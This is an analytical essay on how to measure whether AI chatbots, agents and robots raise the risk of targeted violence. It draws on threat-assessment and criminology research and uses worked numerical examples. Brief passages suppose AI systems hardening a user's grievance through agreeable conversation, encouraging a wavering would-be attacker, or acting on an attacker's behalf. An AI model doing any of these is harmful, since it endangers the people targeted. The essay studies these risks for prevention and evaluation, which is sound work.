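# Measuring how much AI agents and robots add to the risk of targeted violence

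## What does it mean to say that AI adds to the risk of targeted violence?

Targeted violence is planned violence against a person, group or place that the attacker chose in advance, whatever the motive. It includes assassination, which is the best-known form, stalking that ends in an attack, and planned shootings at schools and workplaces. Since capable AI systems came into general use, governments, AI companies and researchers have asked whether these systems make such attacks more likely or more harmful, and by how much. This is hard to measure because attacks are rare, an attacker who used AI might have managed without it, and a system's reply to a dangerous question is weak evidence of what a person could do with that reply.

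The term "targeted violence" comes from threat assessment, which tries to judge whether someone is moving towards an attack. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, applied it to cases where someone who could be identified beforehand poses a danger to a particular individual or group. They treated violence as a process that develops over time, in which a person, a set of triggering conditions and a permissive setting come together. They also distinguished making a threat from posing one, because many people who make threats never act and some attackers never make any. Their definition allowed for opportunistic attacks. Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999), in *Threat Assessment*, used a narrower one, describing such acts as "neither impulsive nor spontaneous", which excludes bar fights and sudden domestic assaults. The narrower definition suits a study of AI because AI could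 most obviously help with planning an attack.

Much of the early evidence concerns public figures. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) describes a US Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. They were aged 16 to 73 and fitted no single profile. People acting alone were responsible for 68 of the 74 incidents. (A lone actor is someone who plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from a group.) Seventy-four incidents in 48 years is about three every two years. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, roughly one year in five would have three or more with no change in the underlying danger, so even a doubling of that danger could go unnoticed in the annual count for a long time.

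Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons cause alarm because they could kill many people, whereas targeted violence usually has few victims and uses ordinary means. Most organised work on AI misuse has focused on large-scale harm. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers' safety policies centre on a few set categories, such as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and automated AI research, and offer little process for finding other risks. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026), who discloses a commercial interest in AI safety services, argues that the neglected danger is violence against chosen targets from a distance.

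### Chatbots, agents and machines

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so its users must still carry out any actions themselves. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code, payments or messages. It can therefore do some of the work itself, continue while the user is away, and pay or instruct people to do physical tasks. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, drone or vehicle, so it may remove the need for any person to be present.

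All three can run on the same underlying model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on prompting and connected tools. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, which can change with the conditions of deployment even when the model stays the same. A safety result for a chatbot therefore does not carry over to an agent built on the same model.

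### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Marginal uplift is the change in an outcome caused by access to AI, compared with what the same people could do without it (the counterfactual baseline). Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for improvement between versions of a model, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to what bad actors could do in the real world. Although the word suggests improvement, marginal uplift can be zero or negative, because access to AI may make no difference or make people worse at a task.

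Researchers can state the change as a difference (the outcome with AI minus the outcome without it) or as a ratio (one divided by the other). Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the chance of completing some task for two groups of people:

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 percentage points | 2 |
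| Experienced people | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 percentage points | 100 |

AI matters far more to novices when measured by the ratio, since their chances triple, but fifty times more to experienced people when measured by the difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the difference doesn't account for how many attempts each group makes. If novices made more than fifty attempts for each one by an experienced person, their small gain would lead to more extra successes.

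The choice of baseline matters as much as the arithmetic. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use or proposed: human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. By October 2025, at least six developers had included comparison with a competitor's model in their safety policies in some form. Anthropic and OpenAI justified this by arguing that strict safeguards on one model do little good when an equally capable model lacks them. (Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm.) But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model can look safe beside those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten releases in a row each added 5% to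 the risk left by the one before, the total would rise by 63%, though no single report would show an increase of more than 5%.

A world without modern AI is the informative baseline for measuring how much AI adds to the risk of targeted violence. Comparing a new model with last year's models measures only how much that one release adds.

### From a model's knowledge to harm

In discussions of AI misuse, "risk" can refer to four different things. It can mean whether a model has knowledge or skill relevant to an attack, whether its safeguards let it provide that help when a user asks, whether the help lets the person achieve more than before, or whether harm follows. Harm may not follow, because people abandon plans, make mistakes and meet defences.

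Evidence that a model knows something is weak evidence that it will tell a user, and evidence that it will tell a user is weak evidence that it adds to the risk. A model can withhold an accurate answer, or supply one that a web search would have found just as quickly. Most published tests of chatbots measure only what the model knows or whether it refuses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers' safety policies for the same reason, because they set thresholds for what a model can do without measuring the resulting risk. A high score may overstate the danger if attackers didn't lack information in the first place. A reassuring score may understate it if several modest abilities work together, or if an agent helps by carrying out a task rather than answering a question.

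### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for deciding whether a claimed misuse risk is an added one. They wrote it for open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone with enough computing power can run and that nobody can recall. Its logic, borrowed from threat modelling in computer security, applies to other AI systems as well. It has six steps:

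1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the way it would proceed, and the people who would attempt it with their resources. A lone actor with little money and a state-backed team are separate threats and need separate analyses.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already occurs without the AI in question.
3. Describe the existing defences. For targeted violence these include physical protection, police work, and the relatives or colleagues who report leakage, the disclosure of violent intent to others before an attack.
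4. Assemble evidence of the marginal risk. Only now does the analyst ask what the AI changes, given the risk and the defences already present. A model that repeats public information may change very little.
5. Judge how easily society can defend against whatever is new. Defences adapt, and AI can contribute to them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and how readily attackers will take them up.

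Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, they added, but it cannot show by itself that the risk has grown. They also tried the steps on two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But they found a considerable marginal risk for sexualised images of real people made without consent, where there were clear cases of harm and few plausible defences.

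Those verdicts describe the models of early 2024, and analysts need to redo the fourth and fifth steps as models change. The framework's designers acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, and that it cannot cover a threat nobody has identified. For targeted violence, the harder problem is that the fourth step lists the evidence an analyst needs but provides no common unit for adding it up.

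### Expected harm and its four factors

A simple product supplies the unit:

**expected harm = people with intent × share who attempt × share who succeed × harm per success**

All four terms refer to the same kind of attack over the same period, such as a year. The share who succeed is a share of those who attempt an attack, and harm per success is an average over successful attacks. An attack must count as a success if it causes harm, even if the attacker hoped for more. Otherwise the total would omit injuries from attacks that failed in their purpose. The marginal uplift in expected harm is the product of the four terms with AI minus their product without it.

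The formula closely resembles the one Murray and colleagues use, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Repeated attempts are normal in cybercrime but much less so in targeted violence. In the Secret Service study, 67 lone individuals accounted for 68 incidents. The share of people who make an attempt is therefore a reasonable replacement for the rate of attempts, at least until machines allow an attacker to try again.

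Because the four factors multiply, expected harm would slightly more than double if AI raised each of them by 20%. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. If attempts rose by 25% and the share that succeed fell by 20%, the number of successful attempts would stay the same.

AI could raise or lower the number of people who intend violence without giving anyone practical help. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis prompted in part by two incidents in April 2026, places AI in a line of technologies whose perceived harms have provoked violence against the people and institutions behind them. In HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, Michael Varga adds that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot may harden a grievance that a user already holds. Varga sells a product meant to detect such influence, and neither article estimates how often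 these effects occur. It is equally conceivable that a chatbot could reduce intent by challenging a violent idea or directing the user to help, which is a small part of what threat assessors try to do.

The share of people who attempt an attack depends on how difficult and dangerous it seems. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that AI lowers barriers and lets individuals and small groups do more. But a person who plans an attack with a commercial chatbot reveals the plan to a company, which may notice. Fein and Vossekuil report that American police and security officers deal with thousands of people a year who show an inappropriate interest in a public figure. If software helped officers find the few serious cases, they could stop more plots before an attempt.

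Better preparation would raise the share of attackers who succeed. Confident but mistaken advice would lower it, as would AI that helps guards or investigators recognise an attack in progress. The harm done by each successful attack could also rise or fall. More capable tools might injure more people, but a more precisely targeted attack might spare bystanders, and faster emergency care would reduce deaths whatever the method.

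The factors also depend on one another, so measuring only one can mislead. Suppose that of 1,000 people with intent, ten attempt an attack and five succeed. If AI encourages ten more, less able people to try, and two of them succeed, the success rate drops from 50% to 35%, but successful attacks rise from five to seven. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their calculations, which do not let the number of attackers grow as success becomes more likely.

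Nobody has yet estimated these terms for targeted violence. The nearest worked example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack using estimates from human experts and from language models prompted to act as experts. In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the AI of the time than with little or none. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the damage) than about the chance of success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against relying on their exact figures, and cybercrime produces more data than assassination does. Still, the pattern of disagreement is a warning for research on violence, because testing a model, or a person using one, provides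 evidence most directly about the chance of success, where the experts already disagreed less.

### Distance, delay, attribution and cost

The formula doesn't specify how AI would alter an attack. AI could do so by changing any of four features of the attack, each of which affects more than one factor in the formula.

Distance is the physical or psychological separation between the attacker and the harm. It may raise the share who attempt an attack, because a person who would not face a victim, or accept being shot or arrested at the scene, might act from elsewhere. It may raise or lower the share who succeed, because an absent attacker does not have to get past a guard but cannot easily respond when something goes wrong. Harm per success may change for the same reasons.

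Delay is the time between the attacker's last action and the harm. Lead time is the time an attacker needs to prepare before that action. A long delay might embolden someone who wants to be far away when the harm occurs, which would raise the share who attempt an attack. It also gives the target time to change plans and other people time to discover the danger, which lowers the share who succeed.

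Attribution means identifying who is responsible for an attack or a plot. If attackers expect to stay unidentified, the threat of punishment deters them less, and more may attempt an attack. The size of this effect is uncertain for targeted violence, since Fein and colleagues point out that a long prison sentence may not deter a person who is desperate for revenge or prepared to die. Attribution before an attack reduces the share of attackers who succeed, because police can stop a plotter they have identified. An AI agent might make attribution harder by obscuring who gave an order, or easier by leaving account records and logs that a person acting alone would not have created.

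An attack takes money, skill, effort and lead time, and may require recruiting others. Reducing these requirements should raise the share of would-be attackers who make an attempt, and it may raise the share who succeed if they put what they save into better preparation. The effect depends on the kind of system. A chatbot can make it easier to learn how to carry out an attack, an agent can reduce the work of carrying it out, and a robot or drone might let an attacker act from a distance, though many lone actors could not afford one.

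## What decides whether someone who intends an attack carries it out?

Many people who threaten violence never attempt it. Criminologists explain part of the gap between intention and action by looking at offenders' choices and the conditions in which they make them. The most influential account is the rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke set out in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986). They assumed that people offend to gain something, such as money, status, revenge or attention for a cause, and that they weigh the gain against the effort and risk they expect.

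Cornish and Clarke relied on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people choose with limited time, information and ability, and often settle for an option that seems good enough. An offender can be rational in this sense and still calculate poorly, be frightened or badly informed, or have an aim that makes no sense to anyone else.

They also separated the decision to become involved in crime from the decisions an offender makes during a single offence. Becoming involved may take years and depends a lot on upbringing and companions, while choices during an offence are quicker and depend more on immediate circumstances. A chatbot that feeds a grievance could affect involvement, and an agent that takes over some of the preparation could affect the offence itself.

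If conditions affect these choices, changing the conditions should prevent some offences even when nobody's character changes. Clarke called this approach situational crime prevention. Its measures make an offence harder or riskier, reduce what the offender gains, or remove provocations and the excuses offenders use to justify themselves. Steering locks, for example, prevent some car thefts without changing why people steal cars.

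### The four pillars of opportunity

Clarke and Graeme Newman extended the approach to political violence in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006). They held that terrorism is "a form of crime in all essential respects", which LaFree (2023) quotes in *Toward a Criminology of Terrorism* as the most direct link between criminology and terrorism research. Clarke and Newman divided the opportunity structure, meaning the surroundings that make an offence easier or harder, into four pillars. Targets are the people and places an attacker might choose. Weapons are the means of causing the harm. Tools are everyday products and services that help the attacker, such as a phone. Facilitating conditions are the wider social and physical arrangements that make an attack easier.

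Clarke and Newman drew up checklists to help defenders rate three of the pillars: targets (EVIL DONE), weapons (MURDEROUS) and facilitating conditions (ESEER). Critics had objected that the number of possible targets makes situational prevention of terrorism hopelessly expensive. Clarke and Newman replied that the danger is unevenly spread, so a systematic rating can show where protection should go first. Such a rating only ranks options, so an analyst cannot use it as the probability of an attack in the expected-harm formula.

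According to *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, 2019), proponents of the approach also assume a practically unlimited supply of aggrieved people, so they expect little from removing individual terrorists. In the formula, they hold the number of people with intent fixed and work on the other factors. That is reasonable when studying locks and guards, but it would be a mistake when studying chatbots, which might change that number.

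An AI agent would fit most naturally among the tools, and cheap general access to such agents could count as a facilitating condition. Researchers know less about both than about targets, and they have done little to test these parts of the theory. Freilich and colleagues named the tools pillar as one that researchers had been unable to evaluate fully because of problems with data and methods. A later book chapter of the same name, *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (2021), still called for more work on weapons, tools and facilitating conditions.

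### Attacks as sequences of steps

The pillars describe what surrounds an attacker, while a crime script sets out the steps an offender must complete, in order, from preparation to aftermath. It also records what each step requires and who might interrupt it. Cornish introduced crime scripts in 1994, borrowing the term from psychologists who had noticed that people store familiar activities as sequences, such as arriving at a restaurant, ordering, eating and paying. The Rockefeller Institute (2019), a policy research body in New York, took a similar approach to mass shootings, dividing them into stages and decisions at which someone could intervene. It urged researchers to focus less on why these attacks happen and more on how.

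If every step in the script is necessary, a relative, a guard or bad luck can stop the attack by making any one step fail. This holds only if the analyst defines steps by what they achieve. "Reach the place" is a necessary step, but "reach the place by bus" is not, because a person who misses the bus may walk. A step that can be completed in several ways fails only when every way open to that person fails.

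Scripts also differ between attackers. Someone who hopes to escape has more to do than someone who does not expect to survive. This is one reason not to assume that a single script covers all targeted violence.

### Does opportunity matter to determined people?

A locked door may stop a burglar, but obstacles are less certain to stop someone who is prepared to die. LaFree observes that many terrorists believe they are making sacrifices for a noble cause, whereas few ordinary criminals see themselves as altruists. If motives that strong override circumstances, changes in opportunity should have little effect on ideological or suicidal attackers, even when AI makes an attack easier.

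Clarke and Mayhew (1988) looked for an answer in suicide, which most people would consider a determined act. Their paper, *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, examined suicides in England and Wales as the gas industry removed carbon monoxide from the domestic supply. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same period, the annual number of suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, a drop of 35%, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already shown that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group, in step with the falling carbon monoxide content. Clarke and Mayhew inferred that a person chooses suicide when moral restraints weaken and a means is available that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant.

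The evidence from other countries is less clear. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, collected 62 studies from 26 countries. After the gas supply changed, total suicide rose by 34% in Belgium and by 20% in Japan. Gas had accounted for only about 4% of suicides in Belgium and 8% in Japan, so its removal could not have lowered either total by much. Scotland's result is harder to explain, because gas accounted for 46% of suicides there, a slightly larger share than in England and Wales, yet the total fell by only 10%. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that other forms of suicide happened to be rising in Scotland and the Netherlands at the same time, which hid the effect of the gas change. They may be right, but it is difficult to tell a coincidental rise from one caused by people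 switching methods, and the same difficulty arises with attacks.

Evidence that restricting means reduces suicide extends beyond gas. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies and found that several kinds of restriction reduced suicide, although they rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality. Together, these findings are good evidence that circumstances matter even when motives are strong. They are weaker evidence about the size of any effect on attacks. Lim and colleagues note that many suicide attempts are impulsive, whereas targeted violence involves planning, and a person who plans has time to look for a way around an obstacle.

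Evidence from actual attacks bears more directly on the question. In *Situational Crime Prevention as a Harm Mitigation Policy for Active Shooter Incidents* (2024), Greene-Colozzi and Freilich used public sources to build a data set of 555 sites of active shootings and mass public shootings. They found fewer casualties at sites with stronger situational prevention, taking all measures together. They also assessed the perpetrators' motivation, because determined attackers should be the most likely to get past such measures, and found that the association persisted when motivation was high.

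However, every site in that data set had been attacked, so the study provides evidence about harm per attack but cannot show how many people preventive measures discouraged or diverted. Security also was not assigned to sites at random, so well-protected sites may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected casualties, such as their distance from a hospital.

The broadest assessment of situational prevention for ideological attackers is by Freilich and colleagues. They searched for journal articles, book chapters, dissertations and theses on situational prevention and terrorism that appeared between March 2006 and March 2016. They found more than 60, and coded each one's methods and whether it had tested the four pillars. They found "much support" for the approach, but judged that the literature did not yet allow a meta-analysis, which would have combined the studies' results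 into an estimate of the effect. They also asked for more studies that examine several explanations at once. Without such studies, a researcher who finds that terrorists favour accessible targets cannot easily tell whether they chose those targets for their accessibility or for some other feature that accessible targets tend to share.

So the assessment is evidence against the claim that ideology makes opportunity irrelevant, but it doesn't show how much opportunity matters, and researchers have been slow to find out. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025), published in June 2025, is only a plan for mapping the evidence on protecting crowded places. *Investigating the Applicability of Situational Crime Prevention* (Freilich, Chermak and Klein, 2019) had earlier argued that the pillars also apply to public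 mass violence in general, and proposed ways to test this.

Distinguishing the threat of punishment from the difficulty of carrying out an attack resolves some of the disagreement. Someone whom prison does not deter must still complete every necessary step, and can fail for lack of money, skill or nerve.

### What is known about attackers' decisions

Attackers' own accounts suggest that they respond to circumstances, though often through feeling as much as calculation. *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk* (Gill, Marchment and colleagues, 2020) drew on more than 80 terrorist autobiographies and concluded that terrorists of many ideologies consider security and risk continually. CREST, a British centre for security research, lists the main lessons in a summary, *Terrorist decision making*. The autobiographers compared costs and benefits, usually considered more than one option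 when they planned at all, and described doubt, dread and sleeplessness. They cared more about how effective they thought security was than how much of it there was. Those who had got away with earlier offences came to see less danger in the next one.

This fits bounded rationality well, since the decisions depended on perceived difficulty. It also means that AI could change a decision without giving any practical help. A person who wrongly believes that an assistant has solved a problem may attempt an attack and fail, which would raise the share of people who attempt one and lower the share of attempts that succeed. Autobiographies are a selective source, because their writers survived and wanted to tell the story. The writers also had reason to present themselves as careful planners.

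Studies of people who act alone give less support to the image of a capable, secretive planner. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no uniform profile. Many, but not all, were socially isolated. Other people generally knew about the terrorists' extreme beliefs and in some cases may have known about their violent intentions.

The fullest account of behaviour before an attack is the FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018). The study started from 160 active-shooter incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2013 and kept 63 for which police files held enough about the attacker's life, leaving out attacks that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. Two researchers separately coded each case on 104 variables and settled disagreements with the help of a third person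 who had also read the file. The 63 cases had more deaths on average than the excluded ones and more often ended in the attacker's suicide, so they do not represent all such shootings.

In 64% of the 63 cases, the attacker had singled out at least one victim beforehand, so most of the cases clearly count as targeted violence. Where Silver and colleagues could establish how long the attacker had planned, it was usually a week or more. Personal grievances were far more common than ideology or hatred of a group, which accounted for under 7% of cases. At least 48% of the attackers had considered or attempted suicide at some point. The files were inconclusive for another 44%, so the true share could be much higher.

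In 35 of the 63 cases (56%), the attacker leaked their violent intent. Seven of the eight attackers under 18 did so, compared with about half of the adults. The disclosures were often vague. Of the 40 attackers with a specific target, 16 said something about that target, and others spoke only of wanting to hurt people. Silver and colleagues found no case in which a bystander reported leakage to the police, although in 41% of cases someone had reported other worrying behaviour. People who noticed something most often spoke to the attacker directly, and in more than half of the cases at least one of them did nothing.

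The design of the study partly explains why bystanders seem to fail almost without exception in these figures. When someone reports a threat and the police prevent the attack, no shooting takes place and the case never enters the sample. The data therefore contain only cases in which leakage failed to stop an attack, and cannot be used to estimate how often leakage leads to prevention.

Leakage is also a poor predictor by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people in a city of a million are planning attacks, that 56% of them reveal it, and that 0.1% of everyone else says something similar. About 1,000 people would then have made alarming remarks, and five or six of them would be planning an attack. A trait that is common among attackers also does little to help investigators identify them if it is just as common among everyone else. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they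 made comparisons with the general population only for mental health and suicidal behaviour, and they warn against using their findings as a checklist. For terrorism, *The Base Rate Study* compares data on 125 lone-actor terrorists with a survey of the general public.

Someone planning an attack who would once have asked an acquaintance for help, or boasted to one, might confide in a chatbot instead. Friends would then have fewer warning signs to notice.

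Much less is known about people who considered an attack and gave up. *Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2020) used life-history interviews to examine what had kept extremists from mass-casualty violence, and identified five barriers: a belief that such violence would damage the cause, a preference for violence against individuals, changes in a person's interests and free time, conflict within the organisation, and moral unease. None of the five is a lack of technical knowledge. Knowledge may seldom have been the obstacle, but interviewees may also find it easier to say that they had scruples than that they were incompetent. A preference for violence against individuals is also not a barrier to assassination.

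Comparing violent and non-violent extremists directly is more informative than interviewing only one group. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence* describes a study of 206 radicalised people in Europe and North America, half of whom had been involved in terrorist violence. The researchers recorded protective factors as well as risk factors, because earlier work had neglected what holds people back from violence. They chose the equal split, so it is not an estimate of how often radicalised people turn violent, but the design lets them look for differences between the two groups.

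### Lack of skill and lack of resolve

This evidence points to two reasons why a person who intends violence might not carry it out. Some people would go ahead but lack the skill to complete a step. Others could complete every step but lack resolve, and at some point they hesitate, lose interest or decide that it would be wrong.

Technical help is valuable to a person who lacks skill but does almost nothing for one who lacks resolve. In the FBI sample, 73% of the attackers already had a connection to the place they attacked, often a school or a workplace, so information about the place would have added little for them. It could matter more for outsiders. Silver and colleagues found that attackers with no known link to a site were more likely to have researched it. By contrast, AI that encourages a wavering person or acts in their place might overcome a lack of resolve without teaching them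 anything.

The two reasons can overlap. A difficult task takes time, during which the person may have second thoughts, their circumstances may change, or a worried friend may talk to them. Someone who abandons a plan while struggling with a practical problem may seem to have lacked skill, when in fact the delay let their doubts grow. Help with the problem could then lead to an attack by removing that delay. A trial that measures only whether participants complete tasks would miss this effect.

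A simple calculation shows why it matters where in the sequence the help arrives. Suppose that an attack has five necessary steps, and that a certain kind of attacker completes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is the product:

**0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.227, or 22.7%**

Now suppose that AI makes the first step certain, raising it from 0.9 to 1.0. The chance of completing the whole sequence rises to 25.2%. If AI instead raises the third step from 0.5 to 0.75, leaving it far from certain, the chance rises to 34.0%. Of every ten attackers who reach the first step, nine would have completed it anyway, so even perfect help changes the outcome for only one. At the third step half of them fail, and there is much more for help to change. The same calculation for each step gives the most that AI could add there:

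| Step | Chance of completing the step | Chance of completing all five if this step becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 25.2% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 28.4% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 45.4% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 25.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 32.4% |

An AI that made the first, second and fourth steps certain would raise the total only to 35.0%, barely more than the partial improvement to the third step would. In a test, that AI might score perfectly on three of the five tasks, which would make the increase look much larger than it was. If half of the attackers lose their nerve at the third step, better instructions will not raise its probability above 0.5.

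Halving the probability of any one step halves the probability that the attack is carried out, so a defender does not need to find the weakest step. Bad advice from an AI can also lower the overall probability. If an AI made the first step certain but misled people at the third, lowering that step's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the overall probability would fall to 20.2%, below what it would be without the AI.

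Help can also take forms other than knowledge. If a person who fails at the third step can try once more, with the same chance and no penalty, the probability of completing it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the same increase that produced the 34.0%. An AI agent that is no more skilled than its user, but can keep repeating a task after a person would tire or become discouraged, could therefore have a considerable effect where failure is harmless and little where one failure ends the plan.

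The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the example. A person's competence and determination affect every step, so someone who does well at one step tends to do well at the others. Suppose a plan has two steps, and half the people who try it always complete both while the other half always fail both. Each step has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%, but half of these people succeed. If help made the first step certain for everyone, multiplying would give 50%, but the actual success rate would not change, because the people who gained from the help would all fail at the second step.

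Researchers therefore need to know how well different kinds of people do at each step without AI. They cannot learn this from completed attacks alone, because everyone who completed an attack got through every necessary step. In *Mass Outcome or Mass Intent?*, Greene-Colozzi and Silva propose defining public mass shootings by the attacker's intent, with no minimum number of casualties, and recording completed, attempted, failed and foiled attacks together. Such records would show more of where plans fail, but would still omit people who gave up before anyone else knew of their plans.

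## When a new method appears, do attacks increase or only change form?

Someone who finds one kind of attack too difficult may give up or switch to another. Criminologists call this switch displacement. It can be a change in the place, time, target, method or type of offending, and it can also happen because another option has become easier. If everyone who used an AI agent in an attack would have attacked without one, AI would have changed the form of the attacks but not the number of attempts.

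### The kinds of displacement

The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a US Justice Department guide for police, gives the example of alley gates installed to stop burglars entering houses from the rear. A burglar might respond by breaking in at the front (tactical displacement), burgling businesses instead (target displacement), taking up robbery (offence displacement), moving to another neighbourhood (spatial displacement), or coming at an hour when someone leaves the gates open (temporal displacement).

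Some lists of displacement types add offender displacement, in which new offenders replace those who have stopped or gone to prison. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* treats this as replacement, and reserves "displacement" for changes people make to keep offending. The distinction is important for AI because an existing attacker who adopts a new method is displaced, while a person who attacks only because the new method exists adds to the total.

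Displacement is benign if the new offence does less harm than the old one, and malign if it does more. If a measure protected buildings but led attackers to kill individuals instead, the displacement could be malign even if the number of attacks fell. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places or forms that the measure did not cover. This can happen because offenders don't know how far the measure extends, or because they decide the reward no longer justifies the effort.

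According to the COPS Office guide, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which other places and methods they know, and what opportunities remain. Career criminals are more likely to look for an alternative than casual ones, and offenders who want money are more likely to do so than those who act out of emotion. Targeted violence is hard to classify this way because many attackers are both determined and driven by a grievance. A person with a grudge against one individual cannot easily change target, but can change the time or the method. The guide warns that much of this theory remains untested.

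### Measuring displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which compares crime in three areas before and after a preventive measure. Area A received the measure, area B is where displaced crime would probably go, and area C is a control that neither the measure nor any displacement should have affected. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, the formula is:

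**WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)**

Dividing by the control removes changes that affected the whole district, such as a general fall in crime. The denominator measures the success of the intervention, and the numerator measures the change in the displacement area (Cahill, 2011, *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*). If the intervention worked, the denominator is negative, so a positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits and a negative one indicates displacement. A quotient below −1 means the added crime in area B exceeds the crime prevented in area A. If crime did not fall in area A relative to the control, there was nothing to displace and the quotient has no useful meaning.

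The COPS Office guide includes counts from a project in Lancashire, England, that combined enforcement, better lighting and fencing, and work with young people:

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| A: target | 207 | 110 |
| B: nearby | 178 | 157 |
| C: control | 308 | 318 |

The numerator is 157/318 − 178/308, or −0.084, and the denominator is 110/318 − 207/308, or −0.326. The quotient is 0.26, which indicates diffusion of benefits. The guide's figure of 0.411 is an arithmetic error. If crime in areas A and B had changed at the same rate as in the control area, they would have had about 214 and 184 crimes. On that assumption, the project prevented about 104 crimes in the target area (A) and 27 in the nearby area (B), and the ratio of 27 to 104 is also 0.26.

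Cahill stresses that the quotient is only descriptive, and it is very unstable when events are rare. Suppose attacks fall from four to two in area A, rise from three to four in area B, and stay at ten in area C. The quotient is −0.5, which would imply that displacement cancelled half the benefit. If attacks in area B had stayed at three, the quotient would have been zero.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) carried out one of the largest reviews of displacement. They examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review contains 574 observations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, an online chapter of the COPS Office guide, breaks down 572 of them:

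| What might have changed | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

In thirteen of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could compare spatial displacement with the crime prevented. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. John Eck's 1993 review of 33 studies found substantial displacement in only three. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, which covers 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, also concludes that displacement is uncommon.

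These figures show that blocked offenders do not always find another way, but they are weaker evidence about new methods of attack. Nearly half of the observations concern movement between places, and only 49 concern method. The reviewers recorded whether the data were consistent with displacement, and the Center's *Appendix A* cautions that many evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer. Displacement can also go undetected when offenders move outside the area that supplied the data or turn to crimes that victims rarely report. Someone planning an assassination may also be more persistent than a shoplifter.

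### Airport metal detectors

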